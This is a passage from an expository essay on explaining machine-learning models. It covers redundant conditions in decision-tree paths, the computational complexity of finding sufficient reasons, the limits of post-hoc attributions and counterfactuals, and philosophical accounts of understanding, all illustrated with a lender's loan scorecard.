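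Some training algorithms search for the best trade-off between a tree's accuracy and its size. Even the resulting "optimal sparse" trees can contain redundancy. In four published examples, Izza and colleagues found that between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant conditions. In a tree for classifying tic-tac-toe positions, one path had five conditions although two were enough. These trees had only five to nine paths each, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common redundancy is in general. The examples still show that a small tree does not necessarily give short reasons, which makes sense because the algorithms penalise the number of leaves and not the length of individual reasons.

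Large trees produced the most extreme cases. On a thyroid disease dataset, one path had a length of 40, but five or six features were enough to guarantee its output. The difference is probably partly because deep trees often test the same feature several times.

### Removing the redundant conditions

A program can shorten a path without approximating the tree:

1. List all the paths that lead to a different output.
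2. For each of them, note which features conflict with the input's own path.
3. Go through the features on the input's path one at a time. Remove a feature if every path on the list still conflicts with at least one of the features that remain.

The method works because an input can get a different output only by following one of the listed paths, and one remaining conflict with a path is enough to rule it out. In a small tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis, the path for a humid, overcast day requires high humidity and an overcast sky. The only path to "no" requires high humidity and either rain or sun. The two paths conflict only over the sky, so the program removes the humidity condition.

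The number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. In the experiments, removing the redundancy from one of Interpretable AI's trees took 0.06 seconds on average, while training took 70 seconds.

The result is irreducible but may not be the smallest reason available. In another of Izza and colleagues' examples, the input has two irreducible reasons, one consisting of *x*₁ and *x*₃ and the other of *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄. A program that considers all the features but removes *x*₁ first will end up with the longer reason, because *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ are all necessary once *x*₁ is gone.

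### Whether trees need explaining

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not regard decision trees as intrinsically interpretable and that trees "require being explained in practice". Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls intrinsic interpretability a "myth" and extends the argument to rule lists and rule sets. In the rule list for the loan card, for example, the refused applicant reaches the last line because none of the five earlier rules applies. An explanation read from the list must therefore give a reason why each of those rules failed, even though two facts are enough to guarantee the refusal.

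The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on equating interpretability with short, irreducible explanations. Under that definition, their theorems and experiments refute the claim that trees are always interpretable. But Rudin's case for transparent models rests mainly on fidelity, and a redundant path is completely faithful. Every condition on it is true of the input, the conditions together guarantee the output, and the tree checked each of them. In the example with the warning flags, the short reason leaves out *d* − 1 steps that the model carried out. The path is therefore better for showing how the model reached its output, and the sufficient reason is better for showing which facts settled it.

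Still, Izza and colleagues have identified a limit of local transparency. Nobody can tell from a path alone which of its conditions are redundant, because that depends on where the other paths lead. A loan officer can follow twenty questions through a tree with a million leaves and see how it reached a refusal without knowing which of the twenty answers mattered. The officer could compare the paths of a small tree by hand but would need a program for a large one, and the program's result would be a post-hoc explanation by the definition used here, although an exact one. The need for post-hoc explanations therefore depends partly on global transparency, even when the question is about a single output.

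The smallest sufficient reason may be more useful to doctors than to loan officers. Izza and colleagues point out that unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms crucial to a diagnosis.

### Ranking models by how hard they are to explain

If programs have to find the reasons, the amount of computation required matters. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose comparing types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their outputs, such as finding a smallest sufficient reason. They count one type as more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question for models of the first type belongs to an easier complexity class.

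The easiest class is polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but finding one may require a search through exponentially many candidates. In the class coNP, the computer can quickly check a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no. The hardest problems in these two classes are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial method exists for any of them. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains even harder problems, in which the computer may have to search for a solution when checking just one candidate is a coNP problem.

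Barceló and colleagues studied three questions about a single output. For each, they proved how hard the worst cases are for linear models, decision trees and neural networks:

- Finding the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the output takes polynomial time for linear models and trees, but is NP-complete for neural networks.
- Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for linear models, is NP-complete for trees, and is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks.
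- Counting how many inputs with certain fixed values get a positive output takes polynomial time for trees. For linear models and neural networks, it is as hard as the hardest counting problems of this kind.

Neural networks are never easier to explain than linear models or trees, which agrees with the common view that they are less interpretable. Neither linear models nor trees are easier overall, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for linear models, while counting is easier for trees.

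The loan card shows why sufficient reasons are easy to find for linear models. If all three features could vary, an applicant could get 120 points. Fixing a feature at the refused applicant's value lowers this maximum by the applicant's shortfall on that feature, which is 30 points for history, 20 for late payments and 10 for the debt ratio. The program fixes the features in that order until the maximum falls below 80, which happens after two. This method always finds a smallest reason because no other set of the same size could lower the maximum further, and sorting even a thousand features takes almost no time. The maximum is the right standard for finding a sufficient reason, although it was hard to defend as a standard for reason codes.

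A tree has no such fixed ranking, because a feature's importance depends on the values of other features. The program can quickly check whether a given set of features is sufficient, but in the worst case it may have to try a huge number of sets to be sure it has found the smallest.

### One reason for every output

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask the same questions about a whole model. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features that is sufficient for every input, so any two inputs that agree on those features get the same output, whatever their other features are. On the loan card, the smallest global sufficient reason contains all three features. The debt ratio is redundant for the refused applicant, but it decides the outcome for someone with a short history and no late payments, who gets 65 points with a high ratio and 80 with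 a medium one.

(The term has another meaning in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025), where a global sufficient reason is a condition that guarantees one particular output. "No late payments and at least two years of history" would be one for acceptance.)

The table gives the results of Bassan and colleagues, together with the earlier ones they build on.

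| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given set sufficient for one output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is it sufficient for every output? | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest reason for one output? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What is the smallest reason for every output? | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

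For linear models, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find locally, for one output, but hard to find globally, for every output. For trees, the global reason is easy to find and the local one is hard, which is surprising because explaining every output sounds harder than explaining one.

A model has only one irreducible global sufficient reason. Suppose that *S* and *T* are both global sufficient reasons, and that two inputs *x* and *z* agree on every feature that *S* and *T* share. Then there is a third input *w* that agrees with *x* on all of *S* and with *z* on all of *T*. The model gives *x* and *w* the same output because *S* is sufficient, and it gives *w* and *z* the same output because *T* is sufficient. Therefore *x* and *z* get the same output, so the features that *S* and *T* share are a global sufficient reason. If *S* and *T* were different, these shared features would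 be a smaller sufficient reason than at least one of them, so *S* and *T* could not both be irreducible.

A program can therefore start with all the features and remove any it can do without, in any order, and it will always reach the smallest global reason. For a tree, it is easy to check whether a feature can be removed. The program looks at every pair of leaves with different outputs and checks that their paths conflict on at least one of the remaining features.

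A single output can have very many irreducible reasons. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and gives a positive output whenever at least ten are true. If all 20 are true, any ten of them form an irreducible sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 such reasons. Finding a smallest one is trivial here because the model is linear. In a decision tree, irreducible reasons can differ in size, and removing features one by one may lead to a long one.

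Linear models are hard to explain globally because whether a small weight can ever change a decision depends on the other weights and the cut-off. Suppose the lender adds a fourth feature to the loan card that is worth either 0 points or 1. It can change a decision only if the other three features add up to exactly 79. All the existing values are multiples of five, so this never happens, and the new feature is redundant for every applicant even though its weight isn't zero. With a hundred features and irregular weights, finding out whether any combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the cut-off for a small weight to matter is a version of the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given target. Each weight still describes a feature's effect on the score for every input, but it is hard to tell whether that effect ever changes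 a decision.

This difficulty largely disappears for scorecards with small whole-number points. A program can add one feature at a time and keep a list of the totals possible so far. If the totals never exceed a few thousand, the list stays short no matter how many features there are. The hardness result applies to models whose weights can be arbitrarily large or precise.

### What the complexity results measure

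Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking concerns worst cases, depends on the choice of question, and is not a definitive account of interpretability. Marques-Silva adds that NP-hard problems are often manageable in practice, because programs that solve logical problems have improved greatly over the past two decades.

A more basic limitation is that complexity measures a computer's work rather than a person's understanding. By Bassan and colleagues' measure, finding the smallest global reason is easy for a tree with a million leaves, but nobody could grasp such a tree as a whole. That reason might also be no more informative than a list of every feature in the tree. The same measure puts linear models and neural networks in the same class for global reasons, although a person can learn far more from a five-line scorecard than from a network's weights. The results are more useful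 for predicting which exact explanations a lender could feasibly compute.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends these results to models that combine several simpler ones, such as random forests, which lenders might use in place of a single tree. If the number of trees is fixed, a program can find an irreducible reason in polynomial time, although the time may grow steeply as the number of trees increases. Finding the smallest reason remains NP-hard even with a fixed number of trees. Combining only a few linear models makes explanations hard to compute, even though they are easy to compute for a single linear model.

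A lender could also accept reasons that nearly always hold. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) examines sets of features that guarantee an output with at least a chosen probability. These sets can be shorter than strict sufficient reasons, but they are harder to find for a single output. Even for decision trees, finding an irreducible set for a single output is NP-hard, but finding a global one takes polynomial time.

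The loan card shows what goes wrong locally. Suppose all values of the other features are equally likely and the lender wants reasons that hold with a probability of at least 75%. The refused applicant's short history is enough on its own, since the lender refuses seven of the nine kinds of applicant who share it, or 78%. Adding the medium debt ratio lowers the probability to two in three, or 67%, because a medium ratio is better than a high one. A program that starts with all three features and tries to remove history, then late payments, then the debt ratio can remove only the debt ratio. After one pass it reports both history and late payments, although the short history alone would have met the lender's standard.

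## What a post-hoc explanation of one output can reveal

A refused applicant who is told that a clean payment record would have secured the loan learns the outcome of only one other application. They may want to infer more, such as that the advice will still hold next year, when they are older and earn slightly more. They could check this with the loan card, but with only the explanation they have to guess, and how good the guess is depends on what they already know about the model.

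### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues turned this dependence into a definition, in a paper they first posted in August 2025 and revised in November 2026. They imagine a user who learns about a model *f* in stages. At first the user knows only that *f* belongs to some class *F*, such as all decision trees. The output for an input *x*₀ then rules out every model in *F* with a different output there. The explanation E(*f*, *x*₀) rules out every remaining model that would have received a different explanation. The sets of models still possible after the output and after the explanation are

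*F*_predict = all *g* in *F* with *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀)

*F*_explain = all *g* in *F* with *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀) and E(*g*, *x*₀) = E(*f*, *x*₀)

Some methods can return several correct explanations of the same output. For these methods, *F*_explain contains the models for which the given explanation would also be correct.

An explanation can rule out a few models and still not be useful. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. A decision tree has the same output throughout each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A user who learns that the gradient is zero at *x*₀ can rule out only the trees that split exactly at *x*₀, and learns nothing about the tree's output for anyone else.

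The definition therefore asks whether the explanation restricts the outputs on other inputs. Let *S* be a random sample of *n* inputs, and let *F*|S be every combination of outputs that models in *F* can produce on that sample. An explanation is informative if

Pr( *F*_explain|S is strictly smaller than *F*_predict|S ) > 0

An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a group of applicants for whom it rules out a pattern of decisions that was possible before. If it is uninformative, then for practically any finite group, every pattern that was possible before is still possible. An explanation that only repeats the output has perfect fidelity to the model but is uninformative, because it rules out no patterns.

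The loan card is small enough that the possible rules for accepting or refusing applicants can be counted. Suppose the applicant knows the three features and their bands, and knows that a better value never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Then there are 980 possible rules for the 27 kinds of applicant, and 834 of them are consistent with the refusal. The explanation that a clean payment record would have secured the loan reduces these to 344. All 344 accept anyone with no late payments and a medium or low debt ratio, which covers six kinds of applicant.

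If the applicant cannot assume that better values never hurt, about 134 million rules are possible. The refusal halves that number and the explanation halves it again, but the explanation now reveals the decision for only the one kind of applicant it describes. Most of what the applicant could infer in the first case came from the assumption.

### What a slope reveals

Suppose the lender replaces the card with an opaque model whose score varies smoothly with the exact debt ratio. The applicant still gets 60 points and learns from a gradient explanation that the score is rising by one point for each percentage point they take off the ratio. If *t* is the reduction in percentage points, both of these functions fit:

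*f*(*t*) = 60 + *t*

*g*(*t*) = 60 + *t* − *t*²/2

*f* and *g* have the same value and slope at *t* = 0 but differ everywhere else. A reduction of ten percentage points brings the score to 70 under *f* and to 20 under *g*.

A limit on curvature would help. If the slope cannot change by more than β per percentage point, the score after a reduction of *t* is at least 60 + *t* − β*t*²/2. With β = 0.1, a 10-point reduction guarantees a score of at least 65, and any reduction of less than 20 points raises the score.

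A limit on steepness alone is not enough, because the slope could still change suddenly. Adding the ripple sin(2000*t*)/1000 to a score never changes it by more than 0.001 points, but it raises the slope at *t* = 0 by 2. A score that generally falls by one point per percentage point could therefore be rising at the same rate at the applicant's exact value. Günther and colleagues prove that someone can always make such a change close to *x*₀ without altering the outputs on a finite sample or exceeding the limit on steepness.

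### Attributions, anchors and counterfactuals

They prove similar results for other common explanations, assuming features that vary continuously.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, even with limited steepness; or a polynomial | differentiable with limited steepness and curvature; or a polynomial of limited degree and coefficients |
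| Shapley attribution | a tree of any depth; or an additive model built from such trees | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | (no such result) | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | a tree of any depth; or any continuous or differentiable function | a tree of limited depth; or a function of limited steepness, if the user also gets the counterfactual's score |
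| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | (no such result) | a tree of any depth; or any continuous or differentiable function |

The result for Shapley attributions is surprising because these attributions are exact for additive models. But if the curve for income can jump at any value, the points for an income of 41,237 do not restrict the points for 41,238. For trees in general, the attributions depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that exactly match the applicant on at least one feature. A randomly chosen person almost certainly doesn't match the applicant exactly on any feature, so a deep enough tree could give that person any output and keep the average the same by changing its outputs for other such people.

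An anchor that holds for 95% of the people it covers has a similar weakness, because any finite group of them could all be exceptions, each in a tiny leaf of their own. If a rule has no exceptions, the user knows the output for the whole region it covers. A sufficient reason stated in bands, like those on the loan card, has no exceptions, which is a reason to prefer it to the slightly shorter rules that hold only with high probability.

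A counterfactual normally gives the output at a single point. If that point is known to be the nearest one with a different output, anyone closer to the applicant than that point must get the same output as the applicant. In practice, programs find counterfactuals with search heuristics that do not guarantee the nearest one.

The right-hand column can contain very little information. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight leaves. The refused applicant falls in one and the counterfactual in another, which leaves at most six other leaves instead of seven. This makes the counterfactual informative, though an applicant could hardly use that information.

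Collecting more explanations does not help, because someone can match each one by altering the model on an arbitrarily small part of the input space. Günther and colleagues use this to extend the negative results to any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap). Even after averaging thousands of Shapley attributions, an auditor cannot rule out any pattern of decisions on a new group of applicants.

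But this requires the auditor to exclude patterns with certainty, which is a demanding standard. By the same standard, a million outputs from an unrestricted model would not establish what the next one will be, yet people routinely and reasonably rely on such patterns. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that are very probable but not certain.

### Random guessing about nearby changes

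An earlier result suggests that the problem extends beyond contrived models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attributions that add up to the difference between the output and a baseline average, and that treat each feature separately when the model is additive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

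A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would lower the output, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose a model gives 20 points for an income of 30,000, 50 points for 50,000 and 40 points for 60,000, and the average is 30. An applicant who earns 50,000 gets an attribution of +20 for income, but would lose ten points by earning 60,000. The attribution correctly compares the applicant's points with the average, but the applicant wants to know how a small change in income would affect the score.

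Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses, for instance that a higher income would raise the score or that it would lower it. They prove that for moderately rich classes of models, including ordinary neural networks,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of getting the right answer when one hypothesis or the other is true. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which is as good a trade-off as the attribution can guarantee.

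They also trained neural networks on real data from eight standard tabular and image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 examples. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to random on images.

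Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by running the model many times on altered inputs. A lender who wants to know whether a higher income would help can try several incomes.

### How simple the model has to be

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple, and they regard their theorems as proof of one version of this conjecture. If they are right, post-hoc explanations are weakest for models that are too complex to read, which are the models people usually use explanation programs for.

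However, "simple" in the theorems is a much weaker condition than "transparent". Even if a tree has a million leaves, its explanations are informative to anyone who knows that it has at most twenty levels. Every trained tree has finite depth, so the negative results depend on the user not knowing a limit. A lender could therefore make its explanations informative by disclosing a fact about the model, without changing the model. The explanations of a loan card could also be uninformative to an applicant who did not know that the lender used one. The theorems do not show that a model must be simple enough for a person to understand, nor do they show how much information an explanation contains.

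They also cover only tabular data, so they do not show what explanations of image or language models can reveal. Even for tables, they depend on the assumption that features are continuous. Shapley attributions are informative if a model is constant within each cell of a known grid, as the loan card is within its 27 cells, but can become uninformative if features always move together. In an example with two features that are always equal, the attributions depend on the model's outputs for unequal pairs. No real input has such a pair, so those outputs can vary freely.

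The definition also assumes a user with unlimited time. For someone who has the loan card, the class *F* contains one model, so no explanation can rule anything out. The same is true for a loan officer with a printout of a million-leaf tree, who could in principle work out which of the twenty answers on an applicant's path were redundant. A program that finds the redundant answers gives the officer no information under this definition, even though finding them by hand would take more reading than the officer could do.

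*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a measure that can capture this kind of benefit by valuing an explanation according to how much it improves performance on a specified decision task. The framework separates the best any agent could do with the explanation, the part of that potential that people do not already achieve without it, and the effect of giving it to real people. The loan officer might gain a lot from the program even though an ideal agent with the printout would gain nothing.

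### Stating how far an explanation holds

A lender can make an uninformative explanation informative by stating the region in which it holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating this region on a short card written for the person who receives the explanation.

Their example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. An applicant with no savings learns from the card that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have secured the loan. Larger savings would also be enough, provided the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing and other credits make no difference. A change of job or in the number of dependants, however, could invalidate the advice. The card also shows that similar applicants, those aged under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks,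 would get the same decision and advice. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with a region of this kind is informative. The region may still be too small to be useful in practice, but the applicant can see that from the card.

Attributions need a more complicated card. In a model that predicts heart disease, a 43-year-old patient's age has an attribution of −0.22. A doctor might plot the attributions of similar patients, see them rise with age, and conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. For some patients the model would predict a lower risk, because changing the age also changes the attributions of other features. The card therefore shows the range of changes in the prediction when a program varies the age of each of the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion. Nobody has tested whether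 such cards reduce misunderstandings.

The regions are easiest to compute for models that are already fairly readable. For a decision tree, a program can check a region by looking at the leaves that overlap it. For a neural network, proving that every input in a region gets the same output is much the same problem as checking a sufficient reason, which is coNP-complete.

### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

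Doctors may benefit from post-hoc explanations that give no guarantee about the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics who argue, partly on Rudin's grounds, that these explanations are rationalisations that provide only an illusion of understanding. The paper accepts that the explanations only approximate the model, but points out that doctors already rely on explanations from colleagues whose stated reasons often differ from the process that produced their judgement, and that false models can still help people understand.

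They claim that even without full fidelity, post-hoc explanations can help doctors predict how the model will behave, be more accurate when they work with it, and justify the resulting decisions.

In an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), explanations made people better at anticipating how a model's output would change with its input. Senoner and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its output than without the highlighting. With it, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

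For justification, Hatherley and colleagues suggest that doctors combine the explanation with information about who built the system, how the builders tried to avoid bias, how reliable it is, and where it is known to fail. They acknowledge that an insincere justification cannot reliably guide action. For example, if a lender blames a refusal on late payments when its model relied on something else, an applicant who clears their record may be refused again.

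The evidence Hatherley and colleagues review is mixed. Some studies found that explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse, or made people more likely to accept automated advice without checking it. People also reported about as much trust when given explanations with no content as when given real ones. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. They add that hospitals can reduce the risk by making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before seeing the system's advice. They do not regard post-hoc explanations as a complete solution.

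None of this contradicts the theorems. A radiologist who sees a highlighted region can check it for a lesion, and so learns from the X-ray rather than from any conclusion about the model. Participants who predict a model's behaviour probably assume that similar inputs get similar outputs. They will do well if that is usually true, even though the explanation alone does not guarantee it. A refused applicant is in a weaker position than the radiologist because they usually cannot independently check the lender's explanation.

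### Exploration, debugging and appeals

In their original paper, Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as heuristics for exploring data and debugging. A developer who sees an unexpectedly large attribution for age can check whether the model relies on it by changing the ages and running the model again. If the attribution was misleading, the developer has only lost some time. Seeing no suspicious attribution doesn't rule out a problem, though, since Hatherley and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can fail to reveal a model's reliance on coincidental patterns.

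Contesting a decision requires more than seeking recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish it from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and asks what to change. A person who contests a loan refusal argues that the lender was wrong, either because they would have repaid the loan or because their features do not justify a refusal at the level of risk the lender accepts.

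Counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can support such an argument only indirectly. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that someone almost identical got a loan, and correctly believes that people this similar should be treated alike. At least one of the two decisions must then be wrong, but it could be the other person's. Similarly, if LIME suggests that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, the model is probably inaccurate for some similar applications, but the refusal may still be correct.

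Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Other models with equally good support give the applicant a different output.
- The lender used incorrect information, and correcting it changes the decision.
- The lender ignored a fact about the applicant that would have overturned the decision.

A post-hoc explanation does not supply any of these, but it can help an applicant find them. If the refused applicant learns that the late payment was decisive, they know which record to check. If the bank recorded that payment by mistake, correcting it secures the loan.

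## Knowing how a model works and understanding why it gave one output

A loan officer could know the card by heart and never discover that the bank had mistakenly recorded a payment as late. The points on the card and the addition are correct, but one of the three inputs is wrong, and that error caused the refusal. The officer would know the model completely without knowing why this applicant was refused. Philosophers have asked what a person can know about a computation and when such knowledge amounts to understanding its results.

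### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency according to what a person knows about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

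In the loan example, the printed card is the algorithm, the lender's software is the code, and calculating the applicant's 60 points is a run.

Climate models often lack functional transparency. Researchers build them by joining sub-models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add local patches, known as kludges, to make the parts work together. Kludges have no basis in theory but can change what the model computes, so a scientist's description of the algorithm may no longer match the program.

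Creel illustrates missing structural transparency with the Dark Energy Survey, whose scientists implemented the same function with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They knew what both versions were supposed to compute, but when they compared the results they found coding errors, including some in numerical integration that other cosmologists had not noticed.

Run transparency matters for balloon-borne telescopes that measure radiation left over from the early universe, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their hardware and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal such an error.

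Creel argues that having one of the three forms of transparency doesn't guarantee having another. Suppose the lender's programmer treats a credit history of exactly five years as "over five years". An applicant with that history, one late payment and a medium debt ratio should score 25 + 30 + 20 = 75 points and be refused, but the program awards 90 points and accepts the application. A manager who knows only the printed card will not expect this. A programmer who knows the code thoroughly may still not know that a clerk mistyped someone's payment record.

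The coding mistake also shows that the first two forms are hard to separate completely. A program with the mistake carries out a slightly different algorithm, so the manager knows the algorithm the lender intended but not the one the program runs. A small neural network is a clearer example of having one form without the other. A person with all the weights can trace how every neuron responds to an image, and in that sense knows how the code produces the classification, without knowing the general rules the trained network follows.

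Creel also argues that being able to follow one run of a program does not make the program transparent. The easiest run to follow might be one that stops immediately with an error message. Even following many runs would not be enough, in her view, because there are always more possible inputs, and predicting what the program will do with them requires knowing how its parts work together. This is the reason to distinguish local from global transparency.

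### Knowing why and understanding why

A person can know a good deal about a system without understanding it. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig calls the understanding of a subject matter "objectual understanding", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives his examples of politics and the presidency. On his account, it requires grasping how the many pieces of information about a subject explain and support one another. Stephen Grimm describes what is understood as a system whose parts depend on one another, such as the New York subway.

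Understanding-why concerns a single fact or event, such as a train being late. Duncan Pritchard has called it "atomistic" and objectual understanding "holistic". A manager who grasps how credit history, late payments and debt combine in the loan card has objectual understanding of it, while an applicant who understands why they were refused has understanding-why.

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses global warming to show that knowing why something happens is not the same as understanding why. A person who has learned from reliable news programmes that greenhouse gases are largely responsible, and knows nothing else about the subject, knows why the earth is warming. But they cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. Páez concludes that they do not understand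 why the earth is warming, because they cannot answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

An applicant who receives a refusal notice with the words "late payments" is in much the same position. The notice is true and gives them a reason for the refusal, but they can only guess whether a lower debt ratio would have helped.

Some philosophers hold that understanding why something happened is simply knowing its cause. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. In *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, Grimm (2014) adds that a person who understands grasps the causal relationship itself, not a sentence about it. His view is therefore compatible with the warming example, since the television viewer knows the sentence but hardly grasps the relationship. Even on this view, a lender that names a cause has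 not yet given the applicant much understanding.

Understanding also comes in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, how well someone understands a subject through a theory depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how justified they are in accepting it. An applicant who can work out how any change to their application would affect the decision understands the refusal better than one who knows the effect of only one change, even if both started from the same true statement.

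### From one output to the model behind it

If understanding why requires answering what-if questions, a person who understands an output must understand something about the model. Páez takes the argument for this from Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*. It runs as follows:

1. To understand why something happened, a person must be able to answer what-if questions about it.
2. The answers depend on how the parts of the system that produced it depend on one another.
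3. To answer the questions, the person must therefore grasp at least some of these dependencies.
4. Grasping how the parts of a system depend on one another is objectual understanding.
5. Understanding why a model gave an output is therefore objectual understanding of the model at a local level.

If the argument is right, understanding why a model gave one output (understanding-why) differs in scope but not in kind from understanding the model itself (objectual understanding). A method that explains single outputs without conveying anything about the model would then produce no understanding.

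The third step is the weakest, because a lender can answer what-if questions about an opaque network by running it on altered applications, without understanding how its outputs depend on its inputs. Páez replies that this is not genuine counterfactual reasoning. Varying the inputs and watching the outputs gives the lender only a weak basis for generalising, whereas knowing how the model works lets a person reason about cases nobody has tried. The theorems on informative explanations give him some support, since a person cannot conclude anything about the outputs for other inputs from a finite number of outputs without already knowing something about the model.

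Páez calls what people learn from varying the inputs "functional understanding", a term he takes from psychology. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, which is a mechanistic explanation, and because its owner set it to wake her up, which is a functional one. He considers functional understanding useful but limited, and thinks researchers who settle for it have partly given up on explaining why a model does what it does.

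This is hard to reconcile with a test Páez later adopts in *Axe the X in XAI*. There he agrees with the philosopher Petri Ylikoski that the test of a person's understanding is correct performance, whatever mental representation lies behind it. By that test, a loan officer who had tried enough altered applications to predict new outcomes reliably would understand the network to some degree, without ever having looked inside it. Step 3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about how people usually come to answer questions they have not looked up than as a strict requirement.

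A deep decision tree is a better test of the conclusion, because a person can reason from its actual workings without grasping the whole tree. A full tree with twenty levels of questions contains 1,048,575 questions, but a loan officer reads only twenty of them to follow one refusal. To find out what would have happened with a different answer to one of the twenty, the officer takes the other branch at that question and continues with the applicant's remaining answers.

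Suppose no feature appears twice on any path. The officer can then try all twenty changes by reading at most 19 + 18 + … + 1 + 0 = 190 more questions. After reading at most 210 questions in total, or 0.02% of the tree, the officer knows the outcome of every application that differs from this one in a single feature.

The officer has what Páez calls local objectual understanding. This understanding is knowledge of how the parts of the tree depend on one another, and it lets the officer answer the questions a refused applicant is most likely to ask. The tree example is therefore consistent with the argument, provided that "local" means the part of the model around the output, not the whole model.

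This understanding becomes less complete as the changes get larger. Changing two features at once can lead to 190 other leaves, changing three to 1,140, and changing ten to 184,756. The officer can check any one of these cases in minutes but cannot survey them all. The officer therefore could not tell from the nearby branches alone whether two of the applicant's answers form a sufficient reason for the refusal. That question is still about one output, but it covers all these cases.

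### When complete knowledge leaves the question open

A manager who knows the whole loan card can answer every what-if question about it, and so should understand every refusal. But the question of why the lender refused the applicant with 60 points has several correct answers, because the main reason depends on the baseline. Even perfect objectual understanding might therefore seem to fall short of understanding-why.

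Explaining why a model gave one output is difficult because the same "why" question can contrast an event with different alternatives. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates this with "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the speaker stresses "Adam", a good answer might be that no one else was there. If the speaker stresses "apple", a better one might be that there was also pie but Adam is watching his diet.

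"Why did the lender refuse this applicant?" can also carry different contrasts:

- Why did the lender refuse the applicant instead of accepting them? They had a late payment and a short history, and improving either could have secured the loan.
- Why did the lender refuse the applicant and accept a neighbour with over five years of history, one late payment and a medium debt ratio? The neighbour's longer history is worth 30 more points, and nothing else differs.
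- Why did the lender use this card instead of one with a cut-off of 60? Nothing on the card answers that.

Räz thinks researchers pay too little attention to contrasts between models. A narrow contrast makes a question easier to answer, but it can exclude what needs explaining. For example, an applicant who learns only how to change their application may never ask whether the lender should have used a different model.

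Räz also denies that every explanation needs a contrast. If someone asks an open question about an output of a linear model with few variables, a description of the model can be a full answer. That description also entails what the model would have produced for any other input. He concludes that people who can grasp the whole model do not need separate counterfactual explanations.

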